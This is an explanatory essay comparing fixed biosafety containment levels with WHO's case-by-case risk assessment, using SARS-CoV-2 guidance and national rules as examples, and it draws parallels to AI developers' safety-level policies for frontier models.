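# Fixed containment tiers or case-by-case risk assessment for frontier AI safeguards

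## What is a fixed tier, and what is a case-by-case assessment?

A fixed tier is a set of safety controls that an authority or a company chooses in advance and applies to everything in a category. In a case-by-case assessment, people analyse one activity, system or use and choose controls based on what they find. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have decades of experience with both. Companies that build the most capable AI systems took up the idea of tiers in 2023 and have since had to decide how much of their safety policy to fix in advance.

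### Biosafety levels

The World Health Organization (WHO) defines biosafety in its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents (mostly microbes, but also toxins) or their accidental release. US laboratories use four biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, each a standard package of laboratory practice, equipment and building design. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define the levels in a joint manual first published in 1984. ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department, itemises them in *Biosafety Level Requirements*.

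BSL-1 is for agents not known to consistently cause disease in healthy adults. Staff work at an open bench in lab coats, gloves and eye protection. The room needs little more than easy-to-clean surfaces, a handwashing sink and doors that separate it from the rest of the building.

BSL-2 covers agents that pose a moderate danger to workers who inhale them, swallow them or get them on their skin. The laboratory restricts access while work is under way and has self-closing doors, an eyewash and a way to decontaminate waste, such as an autoclave (a chamber that sterilises with high-pressure steam). Any procedure that could cause infection through splashes or airborne particles has to happen inside a biosafety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps the agent away from the worker and the room.

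At BSL-3 the agents may spread through the air and cause potentially lethal infections, so all work with them is done in a biosafety cabinet. Air must flow from clean areas towards potentially contaminated ones, and exhaust air may not recirculate. People enter through two interlocked, self-closing doors. An occupational health programme monitors staff for signs of infection and may offer immunisation where a vaccine exists.

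BSL-4 is for agents that carry a high risk of airborne infection and cause life-threatening disease for which no vaccine or therapy is available. Staff either handle these agents inside fully enclosed cabinets or wear full-body suits with their own air supply, and they shower before they leave. The laboratory is in a separate building or an isolated zone and has its own air supply and exhaust.

The packages are cumulative, so BSL-3 includes everything in BSL-2 and adds to it. Anyone who knows a room's biosafety level therefore knows a good deal about its doors, ventilation and rules, without knowing anything about the experiment inside.

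### Risk groups

Risk groups rank microbes by the danger they pose to people and communities, and there are also four of them. Group 1 contains agents that do not cause disease in healthy adults. In Britain, which uses the term "hazard group", group 4 contains agents that cause severe disease, are likely to spread in the community and usually have no effective treatment or preventive medicine.

The four risk groups do not correspond exactly to the four biosafety levels, so a risk group 3 microbe does not automatically belong in a BSL-3 room. Risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels, according to University of Illinois guidance, and a risk assessment must determine how closely the two match for a given agent. The trade magazine Lab Manager explains that the group belongs to the organism, but the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure,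 the volume and the concentration, because the level is the conclusion of an assessment.

The virus that causes COVID-19 shows the difference. *The Approved List of biological agents* (2021), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), places it in Hazard Group 3 and also gives guidance on certain types of work that laboratories may do at Containment Level 2, the British counterpart of BSL-2. WHO's manual makes a similar point. Rapid tests, PCR (which copies and detects genetic material) and virus isolation (which grows the live virus) all involve the same pathogen, yet they are widely performed under different containment, ranging from places that are not laboratories to rooms with heightened controls. The procedure and the amount of live virus the worker handles differ from one to the next.

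WHO defines a hazard as something with the potential to cause harm, and risk as the combination of how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Risk groups rank hazards, but the choice of biosafety level is supposed to depend on risk.

Lists of hazards also need updating. HSE's only change in the 2021 edition was the entry for the COVID-19 virus, and it has since replaced that edition with *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026).

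### Frontier models and AI Safety Levels

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's restrictions. Deployment means making a model available for use, whether to the public, to selected customers or to the company's own staff. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model, such as security for its weights, filters that block dangerous requests or answers, limits on access, and monitoring.

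Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company modelled the policy's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) loosely on the US biosafety levels. Anthropic (2026) later described the policy's core as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model exceeded a certain capability level, such as enough skill in biology to help make dangerous weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. ASL-2 referred to one set of safeguards and ASL-3 to a stricter set. A capability threshold is a stated ability that calls for stronger safeguards or a new analysis.

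The borrowing from biosafety was never exact. Microbes on an official list usually cause diseases that physicians have seen and whose spread epidemiologists partly understand. A new model has no such history, so its developer has to infer what it can do from tests. By the time the results are in, the developer is often already training a stronger successor.

The controls also differ in purpose. Biosafety levels exist chiefly to prevent accidents, whereas the safeguards in Anthropic's if-then commitments were aimed at people who mean harm, by misusing the model or stealing it. Laboratories call protection against theft and misuse biosecurity, and WHO gives it a separate chapter with its own risk assessment. In that respect, an AI Safety Level is closer to biosecurity than its name suggests.

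The last mismatch is in terminology. Until October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" for both classes of models and their safeguards. A single number therefore covered what biosafety separates into risk groups and biosafety levels, which biosafety guidance warns laboratories not to equate.

### Two separate choices

Choosing between fixed tiers and case-by-case assessment means settling two parts of a safety policy. The trigger is what causes stronger controls to apply, and the specification is how the policy states what those controls are. Either can be fixed in advance or left to a later analysis.

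In American biosafety practice, the usual model of a fixed tier, the package of controls is fixed but the trigger is an assessment. According to ASPR, the lead scientist, the institution's biosafety professionals and its biosafety committee together choose the level for each project. They weigh how the agent causes disease, how much of it a person must take in to fall ill, how many species it can infect, how common it already is in the community, what the staff will do with it, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. The level they choose then determines the controls. In the foreword to *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, its joint manual with NIH, CDC likewise calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle. CDC also describes the manual as advisory, while conceding that some people use it as if it were regulation.

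Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California, offers something near the reverse. Under Berkeley Lab's biosafety programme, work with material of risk group 2 or higher needs a formal authorisation, however safe the scientist in charge believes it to be. That trigger is fixed. To get the authorisation, though, the scientist has to submit an account of the work, its hazards, the risk assessment and the proposed controls, and reviewers have to approve it. (The laboratory uses the standard containment levels too, so it is a mixture and no pure case.)

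Anthropic's 2023 policy, at least for ASL-3, fixed both the trigger, which was a capability threshold, and a detailed set of safeguards to apply once it was reached. WHO's current manual leaves both largely to assessment, above a minimum that applies to all work. Most disputes about "tiers" become clearer when one asks whether the parties mean the trigger or the safeguards. A critic who thinks thresholds are too blurry to act on objects to the trigger, while someone who thinks a package wastes money on irrelevant controls objects to the safeguards and could keep the threshold unchanged.

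### Four ways to specify controls

A developer's commitments on the theft of model weights can be more or less specific. The most concrete is a list of measures, such as keeping the weights on machines without internet access and having two people approve every transfer. The company can instead fix an outcome, for instance that a criminal group of a given size and budget must not be able to steal the weights, and let its security team decide how to achieve it. More loosely, it can require itself to set out in writing before each deployment, with evidence, why the risk of theft is acceptable. Engineers in some other industries call a structured document of this kind a safety case. Finally, the company can fix nothing and promise to consider the matter when a more capable model arrives.

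All four exist in practice, in laboratories and in AI policy. RAND, a US research institute, sets out one of the AI examples, a standard called SL5, in its report on securing model weights. Anthropic cites it to illustrate how hard the highest levels of protection would be to reach alone.

| Way of specifying controls | Settled in advance | Laboratory example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | The controls themselves | BSL-3: two interlocked doors, directional airflow, all work in a cabinet | The ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic defined in detail |
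| Required outcome | The result, with the means left open | Decontamination, which WHO defines as reducing live agents to a pre-defined level by chemical or physical means | RAND's SL5: security that can stop top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions |
| Required argument | The duty to make a reasoned case | Berkeley Lab's documented and reviewed hazards, risk assessment and controls | Anthropic's Risk Reports, which explain how capabilities, threats and safeguards fit together and assess the overall risk |
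| Nothing fixed beforehand | At most a menu to choose from later | WHO's heightened control measures, which a laboratory adds if its assessment shows that the minimum is not enough | ASL-4 and above, which Anthropic left largely undefined |

Real rules usually combine fixed requirements with case-by-case assessment. The BSL-2 list calls for an incinerator, an autoclave "and/or another method of decontamination", depending on the risk assessment, so that item sets an outcome and leaves the method to the assessment. The US manual also lists recommended containment for particular microbes, but its *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* tells laboratories to treat those recommendations only as the starting point for their own assessment.

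A required outcome is not necessarily easier to meet than a list of required measures, even though it leaves the means open. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible", as Anthropic notes, and expected it to need help from the national security community.

### What each approach is supposed to deliver

Three qualities come up again and again when people compare these designs.

Predictability means knowing in advance what the rules will require. An architect can design a BSL-3 suite, and a manager can price it, before anyone has chosen an organism for it. In AI, writing down requirements early also makes it harder for a company to drop them under commercial pressure. Anthropic hoped its policy would be "an internal forcing function" of this kind, making important safeguards a condition of launching new models. But predictability depends on the trigger as much as on the specification, so a developer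 may know exactly what ASL-3 requires and still be unable to say whether its next model will need it.

A requirement is auditable if an outsider can check that the organisation met it. A list of required measures is fairly simple to check, because an inspector can see, for example, whether the doors interlock. A required outcome has to be tested, for example by measuring how many live microbes remain after decontamination. If the requirement is a written argument that the work is safe, an inspector can easily confirm that the document exists and that the right person signed it. To find out whether the argument is correct, she has to go through the reasoning again, possibly with evidence that the organisation would prefer to keep confidential. A laboratory can also satisfy every item on an easily checked list and still be unsafe, if the list was wrong for its work.

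Tailoring means fitting controls to the actual risk. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* is meant to let laboratories balance safety measures against that risk "on a case-by-case basis". WHO connects this to money and access, because a laboratory with a small budget can offer more tests if it does not have to pay for containment that the tests do not need. Under a fixed package, a laboratory that wants the cabinets of BSL-3 has to build the ventilation as well. Tailoring can also lead to stricter controls, such as when someone plans an unusually dangerous procedure with a familiar microbe. The same reasoning applies to AI models, because the chance of misuse differs greatly between twenty employees on a closed network and millions of anonymous users, even if both groups use the same model with identical scores on every capability test.

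Safeguards on frontier models could come from packages that developers or lawmakers fix in advance, from an assessment of each model and its use, or from a combination of the two, in which case someone must decide which parts should be fixed. Choosing among these options is partly about risk and partly about trust, because whoever carries out the assessment also decides how much protection is enough, and at present that is usually the company that wants to deploy the model. Biosafety and AI safety have both changed course at least once. WHO moved away from matching risk groups to biosafety levels in 2020, and Anthropic restructured its policy in February 2026, before it had fully defined its higher levels.

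## Why did the WHO replace biosafety levels, and what did it put in their place?

WHO first published its biosafety manual in 1983 and revised it in 1993 and 2004, and many countries used it to write their own codes of practice. These editions numbered both risk groups and biosafety levels from 1 to 4, and many readers assumed that a microbe's risk group determined the biosafety level it required. In the foreword to the fourth edition, published in December 2020, WHO calls the old classification a logical starting point that had led to this misconception. It says that a microbe's risk group does not account for the procedure or the competence of the staff.

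WHO objected less to the controls at each biosafety level than to laboratories choosing a level by looking up the microbe. It had already encouraged local risk assessment in the 2004 edition, apparently without breaking this habit, and in the fourth edition it stopped using the numbered levels that made the habit so easy.

### The case made in Science

*Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards* (2018), by Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues, had set out the argument in *Science* more than two years earlier. Kojima worked at WHO and coordinated the fourth edition. The other six, from institutions in five countries, are the same six people WHO lists as the manual's scientific contributors. The article is therefore close to the manual writers' own case for their approach, although they wrote it in a personal capacity.

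They argued that giving risk groups and biosafety levels matching numbers had made risk assessment look unnecessary. If the risk group seems to settle the level, nobody needs to ask what the staff will do with the microbe. Their example was Ebola virus, which laboratories have typically handled only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure. They suspected that this contributed to a needless spread of costly high-containment laboratories.

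WHO had also intended each country to draw up its own risk groups. An escaped microbe does less additional harm where it already circulates than where no one has been exposed to it, so the same organism can reasonably belong to different groups in different countries. Over time, many users applied the groups internationally, even though national lists differ.

Changes in technology added to the problem, because a level attached to a microbe stays the same when a laboratory switches to a safer method. PCR, which dates from the year the manual first appeared, has since replaced culture as the main way to diagnose many infections. It exposes staff to much less danger because they do not have to grow the live microbe.

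Finally, Kojima and colleagues cited a review of recent laboratory-acquired infections, which attributed most of them to human factors such as misused protective equipment, poor or ignored risk assessments, missing written procedures and insufficient training, and few to engineering failures. Yet at the higher biosafety levels, they wrote, complicated ventilation and waste systems tend to take precedence over training. Laboratories in poorer countries often strive for such facilities, cannot run them without donors, and may divert money from ordinary laboratories to keep them going. Kojima and colleagues saw no evidence that complex containment makes work safer for routine diagnostics, or for research without high concentrations or large volumes of infectious material.

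This part of the case is weaker than it looks, because a review of infections counts the failures that happened but not the infections that ventilation and cabinets prevented. A small share of engineering failures may therefore mean that the engineering works. A lack of evidence that complex laboratories are safer for routine work also does not show that simple ones are equally safe, and the article does not compare infection rates between the two. Its evidence does support the narrower claim that an expensive building will not make up for badly trained staff. The argument from cost is stronger because it does not depend on infection data.

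The authors proposed replacing the levels with a common minimum set of measures, with more added as the local assessment requires. They described this approach as "more continuous" than the old classification. They also advised governments to put specific measures in guidelines or standards, which are easier to revise than legislation.

### The assessment cycle

WHO adopted this approach and set out the assessment as a cycle of five steps.

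In the **information-gathering** step, the laboratory records how the microbe spreads, how small a dose infects, how severe the disease is, and whether vaccines or treatments are available locally. It also records details of the work and the setting, such as the planned procedures, the volume and concentration of material, the skill of the staff, the condition of the building and how often the power fails. WHO expects staff competence to have the greatest influence on the likelihood of incidents. If the microbe is new and data are limited, WHO advises treating all specimens as potentially infectious.

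**Evaluate the risks.** The assessors estimate how likely an exposure or release is and how bad it would be. WHO keeps the two apart. A low infectious dose, for instance, makes an exposure more serious but does not make it more likely, whereas working with needles makes it more likely. High concentrations and airborne spread raise both. The assessors then combine the two estimates in a matrix, which WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2*, of January 2021, reproduces in a template that laboratories can fill in:

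| Consequence of exposure or release | Exposure or release unlikely | Exposure or release possible | Exposure or release likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Medium | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Negligible | Very low | Low | Medium |

The result is the initial risk, the risk of the work without any control measures. The organisation compares it with the highest risk it is willing to accept. National law may set that limit. If it doesn't, the organisation sets its own, in proportion to its situation and resources, and documents its reasons.

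Before choosing equipment, the laboratory **develops a strategy** for reducing the risk. It can eliminate the hazard by using an inactivated microbe, reduce it by using a weaker strain or a smaller volume, isolate it in a cabinet, or protect staff with equipment and vaccination. Training and written procedures support all of these. The strategy has to be affordable, but WHO warns organisations not to raise the acceptable risk merely to avoid paying for controls. If the laboratory cannot afford the controls, the work should not go ahead.

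**Select and implement controls.** Laboratories first meet legal requirements. Beyond those, WHO does not rank one kind of control above another, so engineering controls are not automatically preferred to protective clothing. Laboratories should look for published evidence that a measure works, or test it themselves, and check that it adds no new danger. A second pair of gloves, for example, can make hands clumsier and an accident more likely. The assessors then estimate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. If that risk is too high, they add controls, change the work, send it to a better-equipped laboratory or abandon it.

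WHO considers a yearly review of the risk assessment adequate in most cases. An accident, new staff, new equipment, a change in the procedure or new information about the microbe should prompt an earlier one. Each review restarts the cycle.

The method is much more standardised than "case by case" might suggest. WHO's separate volume on risk assessment contains a short template, a long one and four completed assessments, according to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* (2022) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals. WHO sets the questions but leaves most of the answers open, and it accepts that the resulting controls "may vary considerably from laboratory to laboratory".

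### From initial to residual risk

WHO illustrates the method with six activities. In each of the first five, the microbe infects at a low dose, spreads through the air and responds to available treatments.

| Activity | Initial risk (likelihood, consequence) | Controls | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR on an inactivated sputum specimen | Very low (unlikely, negligible) | Core requirements | Very low |
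| Preparing a sputum smear for the microscope | Low (unlikely, moderate) | Core requirements | Very low |
| Culture on solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium (possible, moderate) | Core requirements plus respiratory protection | Low |
| Culture of less than 50 ml to characterise strains | High (likely, moderate) | Core requirements plus a biosafety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Culture of more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | High (possible, severe) | Core requirements plus a cabinet and respiratory protection | Medium |
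| Similar work with a microbe eradicated worldwide | Very high (likely, severe) | Maximum containment measures | Medium |

Initial risk ranges from very low to high for the same kind of microbe, which illustrates WHO's argument against choosing containment by the microbe alone. In the last two rows the residual risk is still medium after all the controls, so an organisation that accepts nothing above low would have to refuse the work. WHO tells the laboratory to establish who has the authority to accept the remaining risk, but does not say that the organisation should refuse.

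The scores are also harder to reproduce than the matrix suggests. WHO rates exposure as "likely" for work with less than 50 ml of culture but only "possible" for work that turns more than 10 litres into an aerosol. WHO itself says that larger volumes and aerosols both make exposure more likely, but it doesn't explain the lower rating. If an assessor rated exposure in the second case as "likely", the initial risk would be very high and the work would call for maximum containment. The terms in the matrix have no numerical definitions. WHO presents the matrix as a simplified example, allows laboratories to use other methods, and insists that professional judgement remain a critical part of the process.

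### Core, heightened and maximum measures

WHO matches each risk level in the assessment matrix to one of three groups of controls: core requirements for very low and low risks, heightened control measures for medium and high risks, and maximum containment measures for very high risks.

The core requirements are the minimum for any work with biological agents. They include good technique, training, a suitable room, safe handling of specimens and waste, basic protective clothing, maintained equipment, emergency plans and health checks for staff. They do not include biosafety cabinets or respirators. Many are specific. For example, laboratory coats must cover the knees, nobody may reuse disposable gloves, and ordinary spectacles do not count as eye protection. ABSA International notes that WHO assembled this section from best and minimum practices found throughout the third edition. WHO expects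 the core requirements to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic work.

A laboratory should choose each heightened control measure to address a particular danger found in its risk assessment. It might restrict entry, add an anteroom, seal the windows, filter the exhaust air, use a cabinet or issue respirators. If the danger is an aerosol, the laboratory needs a way to capture it or keep people from inhaling it, but may not need a new building. The common Class II cabinet protects both the sample and the worker, but poor placement or a change in room ventilation can easily disturb its complex airflow. The simpler Class I cabinet may work better where the sample does not need protection. A respirator protects only the person wearing it.

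Maximum containment measures are for the laboratories that earlier editions called BSL-4. Staff work in sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, change all their clothes on the way in and out, and never work alone. Exhaust air passes through two high-efficiency filters in series. WHO says that these measures also depend on the risk assessment, and that it cannot write one set of requirements for every such case. In practice, these laboratories have much less choice than that implies, because they normally have to satisfy detailed national legislation before they may open.

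The fourth edition still grades its controls, but in three groups instead of four levels. An assessment of the activity, rather than the microbe's risk group, now decides the grade. Fixed packages of controls disappeared mainly from the middle of the scale, where BSL-2 and BSL-3 used to be. The lowest group still has a fixed list, and the highest has something close to one. Fixed packages also survive wherever national rules prescribe them, since WHO tells laboratories to comply with those rules first, and some countries kept their levels.

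### One virus, two procedures

WHO's guidance on SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, shows how the method works in an emergency. WHO published *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* in March 2020, before the new manual, and aligned the January 2021 version with the manual's new terms. The example here applies the January 2021 version to a hospital laboratory that tests patients' swabs by PCR and would also like to grow the virus, for instance to measure whether antibodies stop it from infecting cells.

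Much of the information at the first step is the same for both jobs. The virus can travel in droplets and aerosols, coronaviruses can persist on surfaces for days, and ordinary bleach or alcohol destroys them. In early 2021 vaccines were only beginning to reach laboratory staff. The jobs differ in the amount of live virus, because a swab contains whatever the patient shed, while culturing the virus produces more. But staff in the testing room may be new and under pressure to deliver fast results, which WHO lists as a cause of errors.

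WHO leaves the scores to the laboratory. A plausible assessment might rate exposure during testing as possible, because opening and shaking tubes can release droplets, and the consequences as moderate, which gives a medium initial risk. For culture, with high concentrations of live virus, exposure might be likely, which gives a high one. Both fall within the range for heightened control measures, although they need different ones. (An assessor who considered the consequences severe would reach "very high" for culture and so maximum containment. WHO itself did not go that far.)

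In testing, staff can eliminate the hazard early because the chemical solution in the common extraction kits that WHO lists inactivates the virus without heat. Only the steps before that point involve live virus. Culture requires live virus throughout, so the laboratory has to rely on isolation and protection. If it cannot provide them, WHO suggests sending the specimens to a laboratory that can.

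For testing, WHO recommended the core requirements plus heightened measures chosen through local risk assessment, in a facility with controls similar to BSL-2. Staff should use a cabinet for initial processing before inactivation and for any step that could cause splashes or aerosols. Its requirements for culture were much stricter. Air must flow into the room and must not recirculate to the rest of the building, and the room needs its own handwashing sink. Staff must handle all infectious material in a cabinet, where they also load and unload sealed centrifuge rotors or cups. They must wear gowns, head coverings, eye protection and dedicated or covered shoes, while the local assessment determines whether they need respirators. WHO labelled this set "heightened control measures/BSL-3", and it works much like a fixed package. Certain experiments, such as growing the virus in the presence of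 antiviral drugs or modifying its genes, need an additional assessment.

Residual risk should then be acceptable in both rooms, though neither WHO nor the matrix can guarantee it. For example, the estimate for the testing room no longer holds if a tired technician opens tubes outside the cabinet.

The review step followed three years later, in WHO's *Laboratory biosafety guidance related to SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19)* (2024). The recommendation for testing hardly changed, but WHO now allowed culture under measures corresponding to BSL-2 or higher, after a careful local assessment. It kept the equivalent of BSL-3 for work with high concentrations of variants it classes as "of interest" or "of concern", and of new strains with unknown properties. It noted that vaccines against severe illness were now available. Others had been asking for such a review. The *Coronavirus Vaccines R&D Roadmap* from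 CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, includes a milestone to assess whether some of these viruses could safely move from BSL-3 to BSL-2.

### Compared with one level per microbe

If an authority had instead given SARS-CoV-2 a single level for all work with it, that level would probably have been 3, because it was a new airborne virus in 2020.

| Work with SARS-CoV-2 | WHO, January 2021 | WHO, March 2024 | One level for the virus |
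|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid or other test near the patient | Open bench, if the assessment supports it and listed conditions are met | Much the same | BSL-3 |
| PCR on patients' specimens | Similar to BSL-2, with a cabinet until the virus is inactivated | Corresponding to BSL-2 | BSL-3 |
| Virus culture | BSL-3 | BSL-2 or higher, with BSL-3 for certain variants | BSL-3 |

In 2021, a single biosafety level and a case-by-case risk assessment would have led to the same containment for growing the virus. But the single level would have been wrong for testing, the work that most laboratories needed to do, because every hospital offering PCR would have needed the airflow and doors of a BSL-3 suite. Lowering the level to 2 would have made testing affordable but left the people growing the virus with too little protection.

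Few institutions may have followed such a rule strictly, however. Pandemic guidelines from the University of Cape Town call SARS-CoV-2 "a biosafety level (BSL) 3 pathogen", the phrasing WHO wanted to end, but the next sentence ties the BSL-3 requirement to growing the virus. Britain's approved list likewise allows a lower level for some of the work. A table with one row for each kind of procedure can provide much of the tailoring in WHO's example without a new assessment in every laboratory.

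WHO's guidance moved towards such a table. It still requires a local assessment, but it also gives the approximate answer, using the old biosafety level numbers. The 2024 version goes further, because the variant's class now helps determine the containment. Containment therefore depends partly on a category again, although a variant class is narrower than a species and WHO can change it as knowledge improves.

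A single level is still more predictable and easier to audit. Under WHO's method, the safeguards depend on how well a laboratory's own staff assess their work, and the poorly funded laboratories that the reform was meant to help may have the fewest people trained to do this. A single level set too high wastes money in every laboratory, but a mistaken local assessment can also leave staff with too little protection, and they may find out only after an accident.

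## What happened in laboratories after the change?

WHO guidance is not law, so the fourth edition of its biosafety manual could end the numbered levels only where national authorities chose to follow it. When it appeared, the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona called it "the first and most important step into biosafety without biosafety levels" in *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published*, but said its effect on national regulations was not yet clear. Almost six years later, the United States, the European Union, Britain and Canada all still use numbered levels. They differ mainly in how far a risk assessment can move a laboratory from the usual level for its microbe.

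### Countries that kept their levels

The sixth edition of the American manual came out in the same year as WHO's fourth. CDC and NIH kept all four biosafety levels and added a six-step risk assessment, according to ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021). The laboratory identifies the hazards of the agent, then those of the procedure. It chooses a biosafety level and any extra precautions, checks its staff's skills and its equipment, asks experts to review the result, and reassesses as the work goes on. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, teaches a five-step version in which staff set an initial level based on the agent and a final one after examining the procedure. The American process is close to WHO's cycle, except that the laboratory has to choose one of four levels, with additions where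 needed. The manual is only advisory, but Berkeley Lab describes its risk assessment process as required.

European Union law leaves less to case-by-case assessment. Directive 2000/54/EC, which protects workers from biological agents, sorts those agents into four risk groups. A laboratory that works with an agent from group 2, 3 or 4 must use at least the containment level with the same number. WHO wanted to end this matching, but member states must write it into national law. The directive also requires an assessment and allows some exceptions. For example, member states may waive certain measures for group 3 agents that do not normally spread through the air. When the European Commission put the COVID-19 virus in group 3 in June 2020, it accepted containment level 2 for diagnostic work that does not grow the virus.

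Britain wrote the same scheme into its Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations while it was in the EU and has kept it since. In Canada, the Public Health Agency licenses laboratories under the Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, and its Canadian Biosafety Standard sets requirements for each containment level. The agency does much of the assessment itself, publishing a risk group and a containment level for each pathogen it assesses. The two numbers usually match, though the agency can ask for more or less containment for a particular activity.

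### The American review

NIH launched a review of its biosafety rules, the NIH Guidelines, in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). The Guidelines are almost fifty years old and cover research with recombined or synthesised genetic material. They do not cover work with unmodified dangerous microbes, for which American laboratories use the advisory manual. NIH published a draft replacement for the Guidelines in August 2026 (*Request for Comment*, 2026) and is taking comments until 19 October, so the details may change.

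The draft would extend the rules to almost all laboratory research with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects that NIH does not fund. Investigators would have to assess the risk of each experiment, and the institution's biosafety committee would have to independently assess the containment the experiment needs. Under the draft, as under the current manual, an agent's risk group does not by itself determine the biosafety level.

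The draft still sets some minimum containment levels. Laboratories would have to keep organisms that carry a gene drive, a genetic element that spreads through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows, at BSL-2 or above. Experiments with influenza viruses that contain genes from the 1918 pandemic strain, or from certain H5N1 bird flu strains, would need BSL-3 with enhancements. An institution could add controls to these minimums but could not go below them on its own authority, though it could ask NIH to approve containment below BSL-2 for gene-drive organisms. If an agent is new and the American manual recommends no level for it, the committee must ask NIH to set one before work starts.

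The draft also changes who may lower containment. At present a committee needs NIH's approval to lower it for any project. According to NIH's (2026) table of changes, committees could decide on their own for risk group 2 agents, but the first request to lower containment for a risk group 3 or 4 agent would still go to NIH. NIH would publish its approvals, and other committees could then approve the same agent at the lower level without asking again, so a judgement about one laboratory's experiment would become something like a general rule for that agent.

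| Rules | Force | Who can allow less containment than the microbe's usual level |
|---|---|---|
| WHO manual, fourth edition | Guidance | The laboratory, since WHO sets no usual level |
| US manual, sixth edition | Guidance | The laboratory, after assessment and review |
| Draft NIH policy | Condition of funding | The institution's committee for risk group 2; NIH for a first request in groups 3 and 4 |
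| EU directive | Binding on member states | National authorities, within the directive's exceptions |
| British regulations | Law | HSE, through its approved list and guidance |
| Canadian standard | Condition of a licence | The Public Health Agency |

Biosafety professionals disagree about how much should be fixed in advance. ABSA International (2026) told NIH in March that it supported a "risk-based framework" but wanted to keep risk groups, and it recommended three tiers of review, from simple registration to a full committee hearing. It attached anonymous comments from its surveys. One respondent recommended the article by Kojima and colleagues as a model in place of a "BSL checklist". Another wanted software that would take an agent's properties and return a mandatory minimum level, to end the "negotiation" between scientists and managers. These comments illustrate the range of opinion,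 but they received three likes and one like respectively, so they don't establish what most professionals think. NIH has also left the matter open, asking in its request whether risk groups should remain the baseline for assessment or whether the manual's biosafety levels would serve better.

A separate American policy, which NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced in July 2026, covers experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, it replaces a framework that relied mainly on lists of pathogens with one that can apply to any agent, depending on what the research might produce. Whether research is prohibited therefore now depends on an assessment, but the consequence is fixed, since the government will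 not fund any prohibited research.

A list can take effect the day an agency publishes it, but an assessment needs someone to carry it out. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that agencies have 90 days to set up an independent review board and 120 days to publish guidance. Until they finish, projects that NIH flagged under a 2025 pause remain suspended.

### Why inspectors, builders and funders still use levels

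With a fixed containment level, inspectors can ask the same questions at every laboratory. *Biosafety and Biosecurity Challenges Facing Veterinary Diagnostic Laboratories in Lower-Middle Income Countries* describes a team that assessed laboratories at eleven centres in Thailand against the American checklist for BSL-2. Between late 2017 and early 2019 the team visited most of them three times, listed the corrections it wanted, and let each centre explain its constraints before agreeing to the report. Using one checklist, the team could compare centres and see whether each had fixed its shortcomings since the last visit. If every centre had chosen its own controls, the team would first have had to judge eleven risk assessments.

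Builders use containment levels because a laboratory building outlasts most of the projects in it, so its designers have to plan for a class of work. The level also determines what the owner should keep testing once the building is in use. The sixth edition of the American biosafety manual clarifies the annual performance tests for BSL-3 facilities.

Funders use containment levels to decide where to focus oversight. Under the draft policy, an institution would have to notify NIH within a day of any incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including a potential exposure. At BSL-2, an exposure would normally be reportable only if someone needed treatment specific to the agent, or if there was a possible infection or a release that could endanger the community. Institutions with BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratories would also have to appoint a biological safety officer. NIH could not read every risk assessment at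 the institutions it funds, but it can sort incidents by containment level.

Agencies also rely on one another's rules. In the Association of Public Health Laboratories' *National Institute of Health Launches Biosafety Modernization Initiative*, one contributor points out that the federal programme for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins draws on the NIH Guidelines. If one agency abandoned biosafety levels on its own, other agencies' rules would refer to levels that no longer existed.

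### Evidence on how the new approach works

No published study appears to compare accident or infection rates under fixed levels with rates under case-by-case assessment. No one seems to have measured what laboratories saved or spent by changing either, although cost was among WHO's main reasons for the change. The available studies mostly record conditions and habits.

*State of the art in biosafety at the European National Reference Laboratories* reports a survey of laboratories that work on prion diseases, the fatal brain disorders that include "mad cow disease". The researchers sent 25 questions based on WHO's biosafety guidelines, 21 of them yes-or-no, to the directors of 31 laboratories. They still asked for each laboratory's biosafety level and sorted the answers by it. Even for people working from WHO's guidance, the level remained the most convenient way to describe a laboratory.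 The directors reported on their own institutions, so the survey is better evidence of which procedures exist on paper than of what staff do.

A survey in Mogadishu, *Knowledge and self-reported practice of laboratory biosafety among medical laboratory professionals*, measured what hospital laboratory staff knew and said they did about protective equipment, specimens, waste, hand hygiene and accident reports. Good practice on these points matters under both fixed tiers and case-by-case assessment, so the survey cannot show which approach protects people better.

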